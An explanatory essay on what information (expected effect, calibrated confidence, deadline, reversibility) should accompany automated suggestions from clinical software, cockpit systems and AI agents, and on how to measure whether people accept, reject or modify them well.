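# What Information Should Accompany Automated Suggestions: Expected Effect, Confidence and Timing

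## Automated suggestions and the information attached to them

An automated suggestion is an action that a machine proposes and that takes effect only if a person agrees to it. For example, hospital software may suggest a lower dose of a drug, a cockpit warning system a climb, or a programming tool the next few lines of code. The person must decide whether to accept, often quickly and often without knowing how the machine arrived at the suggestion. Apart from their own knowledge, they have only the information that comes with the suggestion, such as what will happen if they follow it, how likely it is to be right and how long they have to answer. This information, as distinct from the proposed action itself, is the suggestion's metadata.

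### Suggestions, alerts and automatic actions

An alert only reports what is happening. Google's guide *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines it as "a notification intended to be read by a human". For example, "Four per cent of checkouts are failing" is an alert, and the reader has to work out what to do about it. An alert becomes a suggestion when the software adds a proposed remedy, which the reader can accept or reject. If the software applies the remedy without asking, it takes an automatic action, and the person learns of it afterwards, if at all.

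The same program can either suggest an action or take it. Microsoft offers an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal) that looks after cloud services. In "review" mode, the agent reports that a service is running slowly because of high memory use, proposes to restart it, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and shows Approve and Deny buttons. In "autonomous" mode, it restarts the service and then reports the restart. In a Microsoft demonstration, the agent also reverses a faulty software deployment by itself and posts a message to the team once the service is healthy again.

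In everyday usage, people mix up these categories. Hospital staff call a message a "drug alert" even when it proposes a new dose and waits for an answer. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a technical standard that connects patient-record systems to outside advice services, separates the categories. An advice service sends back "cards", which may hold plain information or suggestions that the clinician can accept or reject. A separate list, "systemActions", holds changes that the record system may apply without asking anyone. An action's category depends on whether it needs consent, whatever the system's users call it.

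### Four suggestions in use

In the hospital case, a doctor is about to sign a drug order. The record system sends the order and some of the patient's data to an advice service, which should reply within about half a second. A card then appears, advising a lower dose because the patient's kidneys work poorly. The doctor can change the order with one click. HL7 requires every card to carry a one-sentence summary, a level of urgency (info, warning or critical) and the source of the advice. The standard has no field for how likely the advice is to be right or when it expires. A service could put both in the card's optional free text, but the record system could not easily sort or filter cards by them.

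Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and issues two kinds of message. According to a booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a "traffic advisory" helps the crew look for another aircraft. Pilots must not leave their assigned course or height because of it alone, so it is an alert rather than a suggestion. A "resolution advisory" recommends a vertical manoeuvre, such as a climb, and the system's calculations assume that the pilot begins it within five seconds. This is slightly stronger than a suggestion, because pilots are told to comply unless the manoeuvre would endanger the flight or they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. However, the pilot still has to carry out the manoeuvre, and a crew that does not respond takes on the responsibility for staying clear.

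Code completion suggestions are among the least urgent. As a programmer types, an assistant shows a possible continuation in dimmed text at the cursor. According to Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, the Tab key accepts the text and Escape dismisses it. GitHub's *Application card* for the same product says that the code enters the file only when the programmer explicitly accepts it. Programmers may see such suggestions all day, and they can take as long as they like to respond.

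The last case is an approval prompt, a request by an AI agent for permission to take one specific action. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, shows the user a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (npm test, which runs a project's automatic checks) and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer Yes or No, tell the program not to ask again about commands of this form, or switch to a mode in which a classifier, another piece of software, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Either of the last two choices turns future suggestions into automatic actions.

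### Three responses and two kinds of mistake

Accepting a suggestion means letting the action take effect as proposed. Rejecting it means preventing the action, whether by pressing a button or by carrying on with something else. Modifying it means putting a changed version into effect, such as reducing a dose by less than the software proposed or keeping only the first line of the suggested code.

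A suggestion that gets no response is harder to classify. HL7 distinguishes a card that the clinician dismisses, with or without a reason, from one that the clinician ignores. The record system doesn't report ignored cards to the advice service, partly because the clinician may still return to them. An unanswered suggestion in a hospital may therefore have been refused, postponed or never seen. In a cockpit, a lack of response soon amounts to rejection, because the manoeuvre has to begin within seconds.

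Systems also differ in how much they let users modify a suggestion. Copilot users can accept just the next word or line. Microsoft's operations agent lets the user only approve or deny the whole restart. Claude Code lets the user attach a comment to either Yes or No, but a comment attached to Yes reaches the agent only after the command has run, so it can influence only what the agent does next. To change the command itself, the user has to answer No and give the reason, and the agent continues from there.

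A person can be right to reject an automated suggestion, and accepting one does not prove that the suggestion was good. Software can be correct about a drug, for example, and still propose the wrong thing for the patient. *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (Sittig, Krall and colleagues, 2006) lists situations in which a doctor is right to override a drug alert: the drug's benefit outweighs its risk, no good alternative exists, the side effect is an expected part of the treatment, or the patient has already tolerated the drug.

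Overreliance means accepting suggestions that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting suggestions that are right. How often someone accepts suggestions is not enough to identify either. A doctor who accepts nineteen suggestions out of twenty relies on the software too much if five were wrong, but about the right amount if only one was wrong and the doctor rejected it.

### Effect, confidence and time

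The expected effect of a suggestion is what should change if the person follows it, compared with not following it. A prediction that errors will fall is no reason to act if they would fall anyway. Microsoft's restart prompt includes the downtime, which is part of the expected effect, but the reader has to infer how much faster the service will run afterwards.

Confidence is the machine's stated probability that a specified claim about the suggestion is true. The claim needs to be spelled out because "80% confident" could mean that the diagnosis is probably correct or that the remedy will probably work, and a remedy can fail even when the diagnosis is correct.

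A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the machine turns out to be right. Suppose a program has attached 80% to fifty claims. If about forty of them proved true, the program is well calibrated at that level. If only twenty-five did, its "80%" has in practice meant 50%. A single case can't show whether the program is calibrated, because a claim correctly given an 80% chance can still prove false.

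Delivery time is when the person sees the suggestion. The dose card appears while the doctor is signing the order, when changing the order takes one click. A day later, the same card would concern a drug the patient has already taken.

The deadline is the time after which following the suggestion no longer brings the stated benefit. TCAS bases its warnings on a similar quantity. It divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed to get the time left until they are nearest to each other, and it announces "Clear of Conflict" when the advice no longer applies. Hospital cards have no deadline. HL7 recommends that the record system remove a service's old cards when a new event in the doctor's work triggers another request to that service. The old cards are removed because newer advice may replace them, and until then nothing on a card shows when its advice has gone out of date.

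### The release example

The same invented example is used throughout. An online shop released a new version of its software at 23:00 last night. Since 08:00 this morning, the share of checkouts that fail has risen from 0.5% to 4%. At 09:10, an assistant program that monitors the shop suggests undoing the release, which means restoring the previous version. The engineer on duty has to respond. The assistant could present the suggestion in either of two forms.

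| | Bare suggestion | Suggestion with metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Undo last night's release, because errors are rising | Undo last night's release, because errors are rising |
| Expected effect | Not stated | Failed checkouts fall from 4% to below 1% within ten minutes; otherwise they stay near 4% |
| Confidence | Not stated | 80% that the release caused the rise |
| Deadline | Not stated | 09:40, when the shop starts to store orders in a format that the old version cannot read |
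| Reversibility | Not stated | The team can reinstall the release in fifteen minutes; until then, new discount codes do not work |

Reversibility, the last row, covers whether anyone can undo the action afterwards, and at what cost.

With the bare form, the engineer can either trust the assistant or investigate from scratch, without knowing whether there is time to. With the longer form, the engineer knows there is half an hour. If reading the error log takes five minutes, the engineer can read it first and still act well before 09:40.

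It also shows what to check. The 80% is the confidence that the release caused the rise in failures, which leaves a one-in-five chance that something else did. The release went live at 23:00, but failures only began to climb at 08:00. The fault may have gone unnoticed overnight because few people shop then, or the shop's card payment processor may have had trouble since the morning. Checking the log would probably show which explanation is right.

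A mistaken rollback makes some discount codes unavailable for a quarter of an hour and wastes the time spent on the wrong remedy. That harm is small compared with a steady loss of sales, so the engineer might reasonably accept the suggestion at a confidence that would be far too low for deleting a database. The confidence needed depends on how much harm each mistake would do, and the next section calculates that threshold.

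The prediction also makes the suggestion easier to modify. The predicted benefit is limited to checkouts, so the engineer may prefer to switch off the new checkout page and keep the rest of the release. The engineer can also test the prediction, whereas the bare suggestion predicts nothing definite enough to test. If the engineer accepts at 09:15 and 4% of checkouts are still failing at 09:30, some part of the assistant's account was wrong and the search has to continue.

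### The central difficulty

These benefits depend on the engineer using the information. The same information also makes it easier to approve the rollback without checking anything, because the engineer can see "80%", note that the action is reversible and click. If the payment company caused the problem, the shop then loses its discount codes as well as its sales, and the team may spend another twenty minutes wondering why the rollback did not help.

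Some metadata helps people check a suggestion, while some can lead people to skip checking. A link to the error log, with the failures already sorted by software version, would reduce the time and effort an engineer needs to find out whether a suggestion is right. A confidence figure doesn't make checking easier, but it gives the engineer something to rely on instead. Relying on it is sometimes reasonable, since nobody can check everything, but only if the figure is trustworthy.

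Deadlines, too, can both help and hinder. "09:40" lets the engineer plan a five-minute check, but it also adds time pressure. Neerincx and colleagues describe how time pressure moves people from analysis towards rules of thumb, and note that the shift can begin before a deadline arrives, just because people expect it.

The same assistant wrote every part of the longer suggestion, so the parts are not independent reasons to act. If the assistant misread the logs, its diagnosis, forecast and 80% confidence figure are likely to be wrong together, and the added detail may only make the mistake more persuasive. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, advise that systems should disclose when a recommendation is uncertain, arguing that this reduces overreliance. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that people who read of a one-in-five chance of error will act on it, and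 an engineer on the thirtieth prompt of the shift may not read the figure at all.

It is hard to tell from the outside which kind of decision has taken place. An engineer who approves a rollback after twelve seconds may have recognised a fault that appeared twice last month, or may have approved it because the box contained a high number. The approval log shows the same entry in both cases. Aviation deals with this problem by having pilots do much of the thinking in advance. They practise their responses in simulators, and during an actual event the system announces a plain instruction such as "Level Off, Level Off". The engineer at the online shop has half an hour to deal with an unfamiliar fault and has not practised a response to it.

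## What a person needs to know to decide

Whether to accept a suggestion depends on what will happen if the person acts and if they don't. Neither outcome is certain when the suggestion appears. Someone who sees only the proposed action has to guess the rest or find it out. So the action should come with its expected effect, the probability that the suggestion is right, and the drawbacks of acting.

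That conclusion also assumes that the machine can supply these things more accurately or with less effort than the person can. In the release example, the assistant has read more of the error log than the engineer has, but it probably has much less information about what a morning without discount codes would cost the shop.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the machine is right, B the loss that acting avoids if it is right, and C the cost of acting. Doing nothing brings an expected loss of p × B, meaning the average loss over many similar cases. Acting costs C every time. Acting therefore pays when

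p × B > C,

or, dividing by B, when p is greater than C / B.

Suppose undoing last night's release costs the shop €6,000, mostly in orders that depended on the new discount codes, but saves €20,000 in sales if the release is at fault. Undoing it breaks even when the probability that the release is at fault is 6,000 / 20,000 = 0.30. At the assistant's stated probability of 80%, undoing the release saves €16,000 on average and costs €6,000, for a gain of €10,000. If the payment company is at fault, the failed checkouts continue whatever the engineer does, so those losses don't affect the decision.

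The engineer can reach this answer with rough numbers. Acting still pays if the true probability is 50% rather than the assistant's 80%. If the 80% is right but the €20,000 is a guess, acting pays as long as the true figure is above €7,500.

Other values of B and C give other answers at the same confidence.

| Situation | B | C | Break-even probability | Best choice at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
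| The release example | €20,000 | €6,000 | 0.30 | Undo (average gain €10,000) |
| The busiest sale day of the year | €200,000 | €6,000 | 0.03 | Undo (average gain €154,000) |
| Undoing the release also deletes this morning's orders | €20,000 | €18,000 | 0.90 | Leave it (undoing loses €2,000 on average) |
| A quiet day with few customers | €5,000 | €6,000 | None | Leave it, even at 100% |

The label "80% confident" alone would look the same in all four rows, so a single confidence cut-off for every suggestion is a poor policy. A team that accepts only suggestions above 80% in effect assumes that acting always costs four-fifths of the loss it might avoid.

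The rule only compares acting with doing nothing, but a third option may be better than both. Suppose the engineer could switch off the new checkout page for €1,000, and that this would stop the failures in 70% of the cases where the release is at fault. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.7 × €20,000 − €1,000 = €10,200, slightly more than the gain from undoing the whole release.

Medicine has had a version of the rule since 1975, when the physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates that threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. In the release example, the net benefit is €14,000 (€20,000 saved minus €6,000 spent) and the net harm is €6,000, so the formula again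 gives 0.30.

### When a machine should act, ask or stay silent

The same arithmetic can determine whether a machine should make a suggestion at all. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies it to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had just opened and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 sample messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user whether to act, or acted without asking.

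Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. There are four outcomes to begin with, since the program either acts or doesn't and the user either wants the service or doesn't. As the probability that the user wants it rises, the expected utility of acting goes up in a straight line and that of doing nothing typically goes down. The lines cross at a threshold probability, p*:

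p* = harm of an unwanted action / (harm of an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted one).

This is Pauker and Kassirer's formula in another form. Asking the user adds another line. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but when the user wants the action, asking first is a little worse than just doing it. Some invented utilities show the result.

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
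|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Asking is worth 0.8 in either case. Staying silent is worth 1 − 0.8p, which is better than asking when p is below 0.25. Opening the calendar is worth p, which is better than asking when p is above 0.80. The program should ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.80.

These thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted window does more harm to someone deep in other work, so the program should be more confident before it opens one. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold for acting. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold set by hand still implies a view about harms and benefits.

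Doctors face a similar choice, but they order a diagnostic test instead of asking a question. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derive the probability of disease at which testing becomes better than withholding treatment, and a higher probability at which treating immediately becomes better than testing. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks as well as on the treatment.

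A probability threshold works only while everything else stays the same. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, extend Horvitz's scheme to AI agents that can stay silent, ask, assist (by offering a draft, for instance) or act. They note that two situations in which the user is equally likely to need help can call for different responses if the draft is poor or the action is risky in one of them.

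*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on language models. In one task, the model asked questions to identify either an animal, worth 1 point, or a patient's disease, worth 10. A rule based on confidence alone treats the two alike. The paper's method has the model ask a question only if the expected gain in points exceeds the penalty for bothering the user. Across four domains and a range of penalties, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers fixed the points in advance, so the model had exact values for the stakes, which an assistant that monitors a shop does not have.

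LookOut's user sees only the outcome of all this weighing: a question, a calendar or nothing. When an action needs consent, a person has to do the last part of the weighing. The engineer who must approve or refuse the rollback faces the same comparison as Horvitz's program and needs the same quantities. (Horvitz's model covers one decision at a time; as Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, observe, it does not extend to long agent tasks in which early errors spoil later steps.)

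### What further information is worth

The engineer can also look for more evidence before choosing. Suppose the error log would show for certain whether the release is at fault. Without the log, the engineer undoes the release and gains €10,000 on average. With it, the engineer undoes the release only in the 80% of cases where that helps, and gains 0.8 × €14,000 = €11,200 on average. The log is therefore worth €1,200, because it removes a 20% chance of wasting €6,000. This is an upper limit, since a real log can be misleading and sales are lost while the engineer reads it.

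The same log would be worth only €60 at 99% confidence but €4,200 at 30%, because at 30% the engineer has no idea which choice is better. Information is worth most near the break-even probability, and nobody can tell from the confidence figure alone how close it is to that point.

### Reversibility

In the example so far, a rollback costs €6,000 whether or not it is the right decision. But the team can reinstall the release once it notices a mistake. If this cuts the cost of a mistaken rollback to €2,000, the break-even probability falls from 0.30 to 2,000 / (2,000 + 14,000), or about 0.13. Now suppose that the rollback would permanently delete customer records, so that a mistaken one costs €30,000 while a correct one still brings a net €14,000. The break-even probability then rises to 0.68.

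Checking is also worth more when a mistake can't be reversed. At 80% confidence, a conclusive log is worth €400 if the team can reverse a mistaken rollback and €6,000 if it can't. This supports a recommendation in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that actions that are harder to repair should have more evidence and independent review beforehand.

People can also learn from trying a reversible action. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes in an action's value the chance for the user to correct it and the agent to try again. If the engineer undoes the release and checkouts keep failing, the release was probably not the cause, and the team has learned this with only a short interruption.

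Economists have a stricter test for irreversible actions. In an example from OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a forest can be kept or cleared for farmland. The income from farming is known, but the value of the forest will become clear only later. Because clearing the forest now rules out keeping it later, clearing must be better than waiting and then choosing, which is a stricter test than being better than keeping the forest for ever. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the extra value of waiting is never negative and does not depend on a dislike of risk. It comes from being able to choose with more information, so it disappears if waiting brings no new information.

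The effect may be modest in practice. The OECD found few attempts to measure it, and in one of them, on forests in Costa Rica, ordinary questions about the forest's value mattered considerably more. Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. If an engineer is still thinking when the 09:40 deadline passes, the release can no longer be undone.

A suggestion should state how far someone can reverse the action, because "reversible" alone is too vague. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort the actions of AI agents into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further action puts things right at a known and limited cost), hard to recover, and irreversible. An action is restorable only if someone has saved the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

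Their experiments show that an undo command doesn't guarantee an action can be safely reversed. When another person edited a file after the agent had, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in every trial. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Classifying actions was also difficult. Sufi, with help from an AI system, rated 148 tools that already had draft labels, and only 75 of the ratings matched those labels.

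The labels in use are cruder. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard that connects AI agents to outside tools, lets the maker of a tool mark it as read-only or destructive, and treats an unmarked tool as potentially destructive. It has no mark for an action whose effects someone can make up for at a known cost. In March 2026 the standard's blog reported that no client program showed the marks in its approval prompts. The marks can also be false, since nothing stops the maker of a malicious tool from marking it as read-only when it deletes files.

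A description of the consequences helps the person deciding more than a class or a yes-or-no mark. The interface in *Task-State Governance* (2026) previews which steps a rollback would restore and marks the effects it cannot repair automatically. The reversibility line in the shop assistant's longer suggestion does much the same, though it could add that some customers whose codes fail may not come back.

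### Do people need all of this?

The argument above is about what a good decision depends on, so it holds even if people do not calculate expected utilities. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors often treat at probabilities above or below those the formula gives, and that few use it at the bedside. But an engineer who works by instinct will still choose badly if nobody mentions that the rollback deletes the morning's orders.

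Doctors sometimes have good reason to ignore a calculated treatment threshold, because the formula can be wrong. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider whether patients who have had a blood clot should keep taking the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. In the trial they use, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, the drug prevented about 81% of these, and it raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. The usual formula implies that a doctor should be 83% sure of the disease before prescribing, which no guideline recommends. But the "disease" here is the next clot, so the calculation counts the same event twice. The correct threshold for treatment is a 5.9% risk of another clot (4.8 / 81.2).

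A related objection is that experts may need only the action. A pilot who hears a familiar instruction to climb doesn't need a probability, because the system's designers weighed the risks in advance. Extra information also takes time to read. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, note that advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts the expert, and that resolving the contradiction takes time. They propose software that withholds advice when the likely improvement isn't worth the expert's time. This is a good argument for brevity when decisions are frequent and similar, but a weaker one for an unfamiliar fault, whose risks neither the designers nor the expert has weighed beforehand.

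The system could address both objections by comparing p with C / B itself and showing only a verdict, such as "Undo the release." The engineer would have no arithmetic to do and little to read, but couldn't tell how close the decision was, because the verdict is the same whether p is 0.31 or 0.99. The engineer also couldn't see the assumptions behind the verdict, and this matters most when the engineer has information that the system lacks.

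Suppose the engineer learns that the payment company has had an outage since 08:00. The assistant's 80% confidence means odds of four to one that the release is at fault. If the news is ten times as likely when the release is not at fault as when it is, the odds fall to 0.4 to one, or a probability of about 29%. This is just below the break-even figure of 30%, so the engineer should leave the release alone. With only the verdict, the engineer could sense that the outage mattered but could not tell whether it was enough to change the decision. The calculation is valid only if the assistant had not already taken the outage into account, so a suggestion should also list the evidence behind its confidence figure.

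A verdict also depends on unstated judgments about whose harms count and how much. The 5.9% threshold for rivaroxaban is based on counting a bleed as equally bad as a clot. Most patients rate a bleed about three-quarters as bad, according to data that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. For patients who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, it is 0.3%. Whether a patient with a 3% risk of another clot should take the drug therefore depends on their values, even when everyone agrees on the medical evidence. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues likewise found that the minimum risk that justifies treatment depends on the values of clinicians and patients.

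In the shop, the engineer who approves the rollback bears almost none of the €6,000. The marketing team loses its campaign and customers lose their discounts, and both might put the cost higher. The assistant can list the costs separately and say who bears each one, though it can't resolve the disagreement. Some limits should not be weighed against benefits at all. Tang and colleagues treat authorisation as a fixed condition, so no benefit, however large, makes up for a missing permission.

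A short message can show the basis for a suggestion and still be almost as convenient as the suggestion alone: "Undo the release. This pays if the chance that it is at fault is above 30%. The current estimate is 80%, based on the error log. Undoing it would cost about €6,000, mainly from discount orders." The engineer then only has to judge whether the probability is above 30%, which takes less knowledge than estimating it from scratch. Someone in marketing who thinks €6,000 is too low can work out that, at 80%, the cost would have to exceed €16,000 to change the suggestion.

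## How to judge whether people accept, reject and modify well

The acceptance rate is the easiest figure to collect, since the software logs every click, but it can't show on its own whether adding metadata to suggestions helps. It may rise because people recognise more of the right suggestions, or because they have stopped checking. If a program is right 80% of the time, a user who judges every suggestion correctly accepts 80% of them, while someone who clicks "accept" without reading accepts them all.

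### Four outcomes

A suggestion is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. Accepting a right suggestion and rejecting a wrong one are correct decisions. Accepting a wrong suggestion is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

Suppose the online shop's assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right, and the shop compares two ways of displaying them. With display A, engineers accept 90% of the right suggestions and 60% of the wrong ones. With display B, they accept 75% of the right suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones.

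| Out of 100 suggestions | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 72 | 60 |
| Right, rejected | 8 | 20 |
| Wrong, accepted | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong, rejected | 8 | 14 |
| Acceptance rate | 84% | 66% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 74% |
| Cost per decision if a wrong acceptance costs 3 and a wrong rejection costs 1 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Display A has the higher acceptance rate and more correct decisions. But if a wrong acceptance does three times as much harm as a wrong rejection, display A causes (12 × 3 + 8) / 100 = 0.44 units of harm per decision and display B causes (6 × 3 + 20) / 100 = 0.38. Moving from A to B prevents six wrong acceptances and causes twelve wrong rejections, so B is better whenever a wrong acceptance does more than twice as much harm as a wrong rejection.

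An engineer who accepted all 100 suggestions without reading them would also be correct 80% of the time. With display A, the engineers catch eight wrong suggestions but refuse eight right ones, so checking doesn't increase the number of correct decisions. If accepting a wrong suggestion counts three times as much as refusing a right one, however, checking reduces the average penalty per decision from 0.60 to 0.44.

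The ranking also depends on how often the assistant is right. If only half of its suggestions were right and the engineers kept the same habits, they would decide correctly 65% of the time with display A and 72.5% of the time with display B.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Display B makes engineers less willing to accept any suggestion, right or wrong. It also slightly improves their discrimination, which is the ability to accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to tasks such as spotting a tumour on a scan, provides a separate measure for each effect.

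The theory assumes that each suggestion gives the engineer an impression of how trustworthy it is, and that the engineer accepts if the impression is above some cut-off. Right suggestions look more trustworthy on average, but some wrong ones look better than some right ones. A lower cut-off means a greater readiness to accept. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impression of a right suggestion and that of a wrong one. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, then

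d′ = z(share of right suggestions accepted) − z(share of wrong suggestions accepted),

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. For display A this gives 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03, and for display B 0.675 + 0.524 = 1.20.

A team can move the cut-off by telling engineers to refuse when in doubt, but improving discrimination requires better evidence or more careful checking. If engineers using display B were less cautious and accepted 60% of wrong suggestions, as they do with A, the model predicts that they would accept 93% of the right ones. 82% of their decisions would then be correct, more than with display A. So B's lower accuracy in the table comes from the engineers' caution, even though B gives them more useful information than A does.

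In practice, people are rather poor at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice, and they tend to keep their own answer in both cases. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and recognising faked videos. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it contradicted a person's own judgment, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

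Researchers can calculate such rates only if they know what the person would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records the user's initial decision and whether the user changes it after seeing the advice. A hospital dose card happens to allow the same comparison because it appears after the doctor has written an order. With an approval prompt, the user sees the agent's command before forming a view, so there is no initial decision to compare.

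Berger and colleagues recommend instead that a person and the AI judge each case independently and that a second person break any tie. This raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points on average. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. This 18-point gap is not much wider than the 14-point gap for people who received advice. Most of the gain came from siding more often with an AI that was usually right. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the advantage would disappear if a wrong acceptance did about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. In an emergency room, the ratio might well be higher.

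Accepting a suggestion that turns out to be wrong can still be a good decision. Accepting the rollback at a well-calibrated 80% confidence is sensible, even the one time in five when the payment company turns out to be at fault. The table would still record that case as overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging reliance by outcomes leads to a contradiction. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed the AI too little. Yet researchers who sort the mistakes by outcome often find that most came from accepting bad advice, and conclude that people followed it too much.

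Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the reliance of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They then divide the loss relative to that ideal into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too seldom and the other from following it in the wrong cases. We can apply a simplified version to the two displays by using an all-knowing judge as the ideal. Engineers using display A accept 84 suggestions. An all-knowing judge who had to accept 84 would take all 80 right ones and four wrong ones. Four of the engineers' 20 mistakes therefore come from accepting too often, and the other 16 from failing to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. With display B, 14 of the 26 mistakes come from accepting too seldom and 12 from failing to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

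Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge the AI's general accuracy may need to be told what it is, while people who know it but still choose badly may need better incentives or a clearer presentation of the evidence.

### When most rejections are right

A low acceptance rate can be as misleading as a high one. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of hospital prescribing software, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians then judged whether the overrides were appropriate.

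In the study with the highest override rate, by Straichman and colleagues, doctors overrode 96.2% of alerts, and a pharmacist considered 84.5% of those overrides appropriate. Out of every 1,000 alerts, that is about 813 appropriate overrides and 149 inappropriate ones. Cho and colleagues studied dosing alerts for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode fewer of these, 78.2%, but only 29.4% of the overrides were appropriate. That is about 552 inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts, nearly four times as many as in the Straichman study.

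In one study, Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. A manager who saw only the override rates would have no reason to treat the two kinds of alert differently.

The reviewers' verdicts are open to question. Each study set its own criteria, and the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers could accept "will monitor" as a reason for an override, though it protects the patient only if somebody does the monitoring. They also looked only at alerts that doctors overrode, not at those doctors obeyed, so their verdicts cover only two of the four outcomes. Low rejection rates are hard to interpret too, because when users reject very few of an AI agent's commands, it is unclear whether the agent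 is nearly always right or the users aren't reading the commands.

### Modified suggestions

People can also follow a suggestion partway, which the four outcomes don't capture. Where the suggestion is a number, psychologists use a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (suggestion − first answer).

Suppose a doctor plans to prescribe 100 mg of a drug, the software suggests 60 mg, and the doctor orders 80 mg. The weight of advice is (80 − 100) / (60 − 100) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the suggestion, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it.

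This measures how much the suggestion influenced the doctor, whether or not it should have. The doctor should have moved all the way to 60 mg if that was the best dose, and stayed at 100 mg if that was best. Over many cases, the best weight for the software's suggestions depends on whether the doctor or the software is more accurate. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, and the doctor's are typically twice as large, the best weight for the software is 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8. A doctor who always chooses the midpoint gives the software a weight of 0.5, which is too low in this case.

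Letting people modify a suggestion also affects whether they use it at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast students' scores on a standardised test and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to take its forecasts as they were, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. In a second experiment, changing the limit to two, five or ten points made little difference to how many people chose the model, so participants seemed to want some control over the forecast, but not necessarily much.

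People who could adjust the model also forecast better, because they used it more and it was more accurate than they were. If the model had been less accurate than its users, being able to adjust it would presumably have led them to make worse forecasts. An "edit" button can therefore lead people to use a suggestion more without correcting it much, so frequent small edits don't prove careful review.

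An edit is a real correction if it removes what was wrong with the suggestion. If the right dose is 40 mg and the doctor changes a suggested 60 mg to 55 mg, the edit removes only a quarter of the error. Measuring how much of the error an edit removes requires cases with a known right answer, so in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) deliberately made marks too harsh or too lenient and had education experts revise them.

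The size of an edit is a poor guide to its value when the suggestion isn't a number. In code, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" can fix a serious bug, which renaming every variable would leave in place. In the release example, switching off only the new checkout page is a sensible improvement if the release caused the failures. If the payment company caused them, the modified remedy is still wrong, and the engineer would have done better to set the assistant's diagnosis aside and start from the error log.

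Even experienced people find it difficult to start again. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed prices influenced their judgments as strongly as those of students, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, whereas the agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood.

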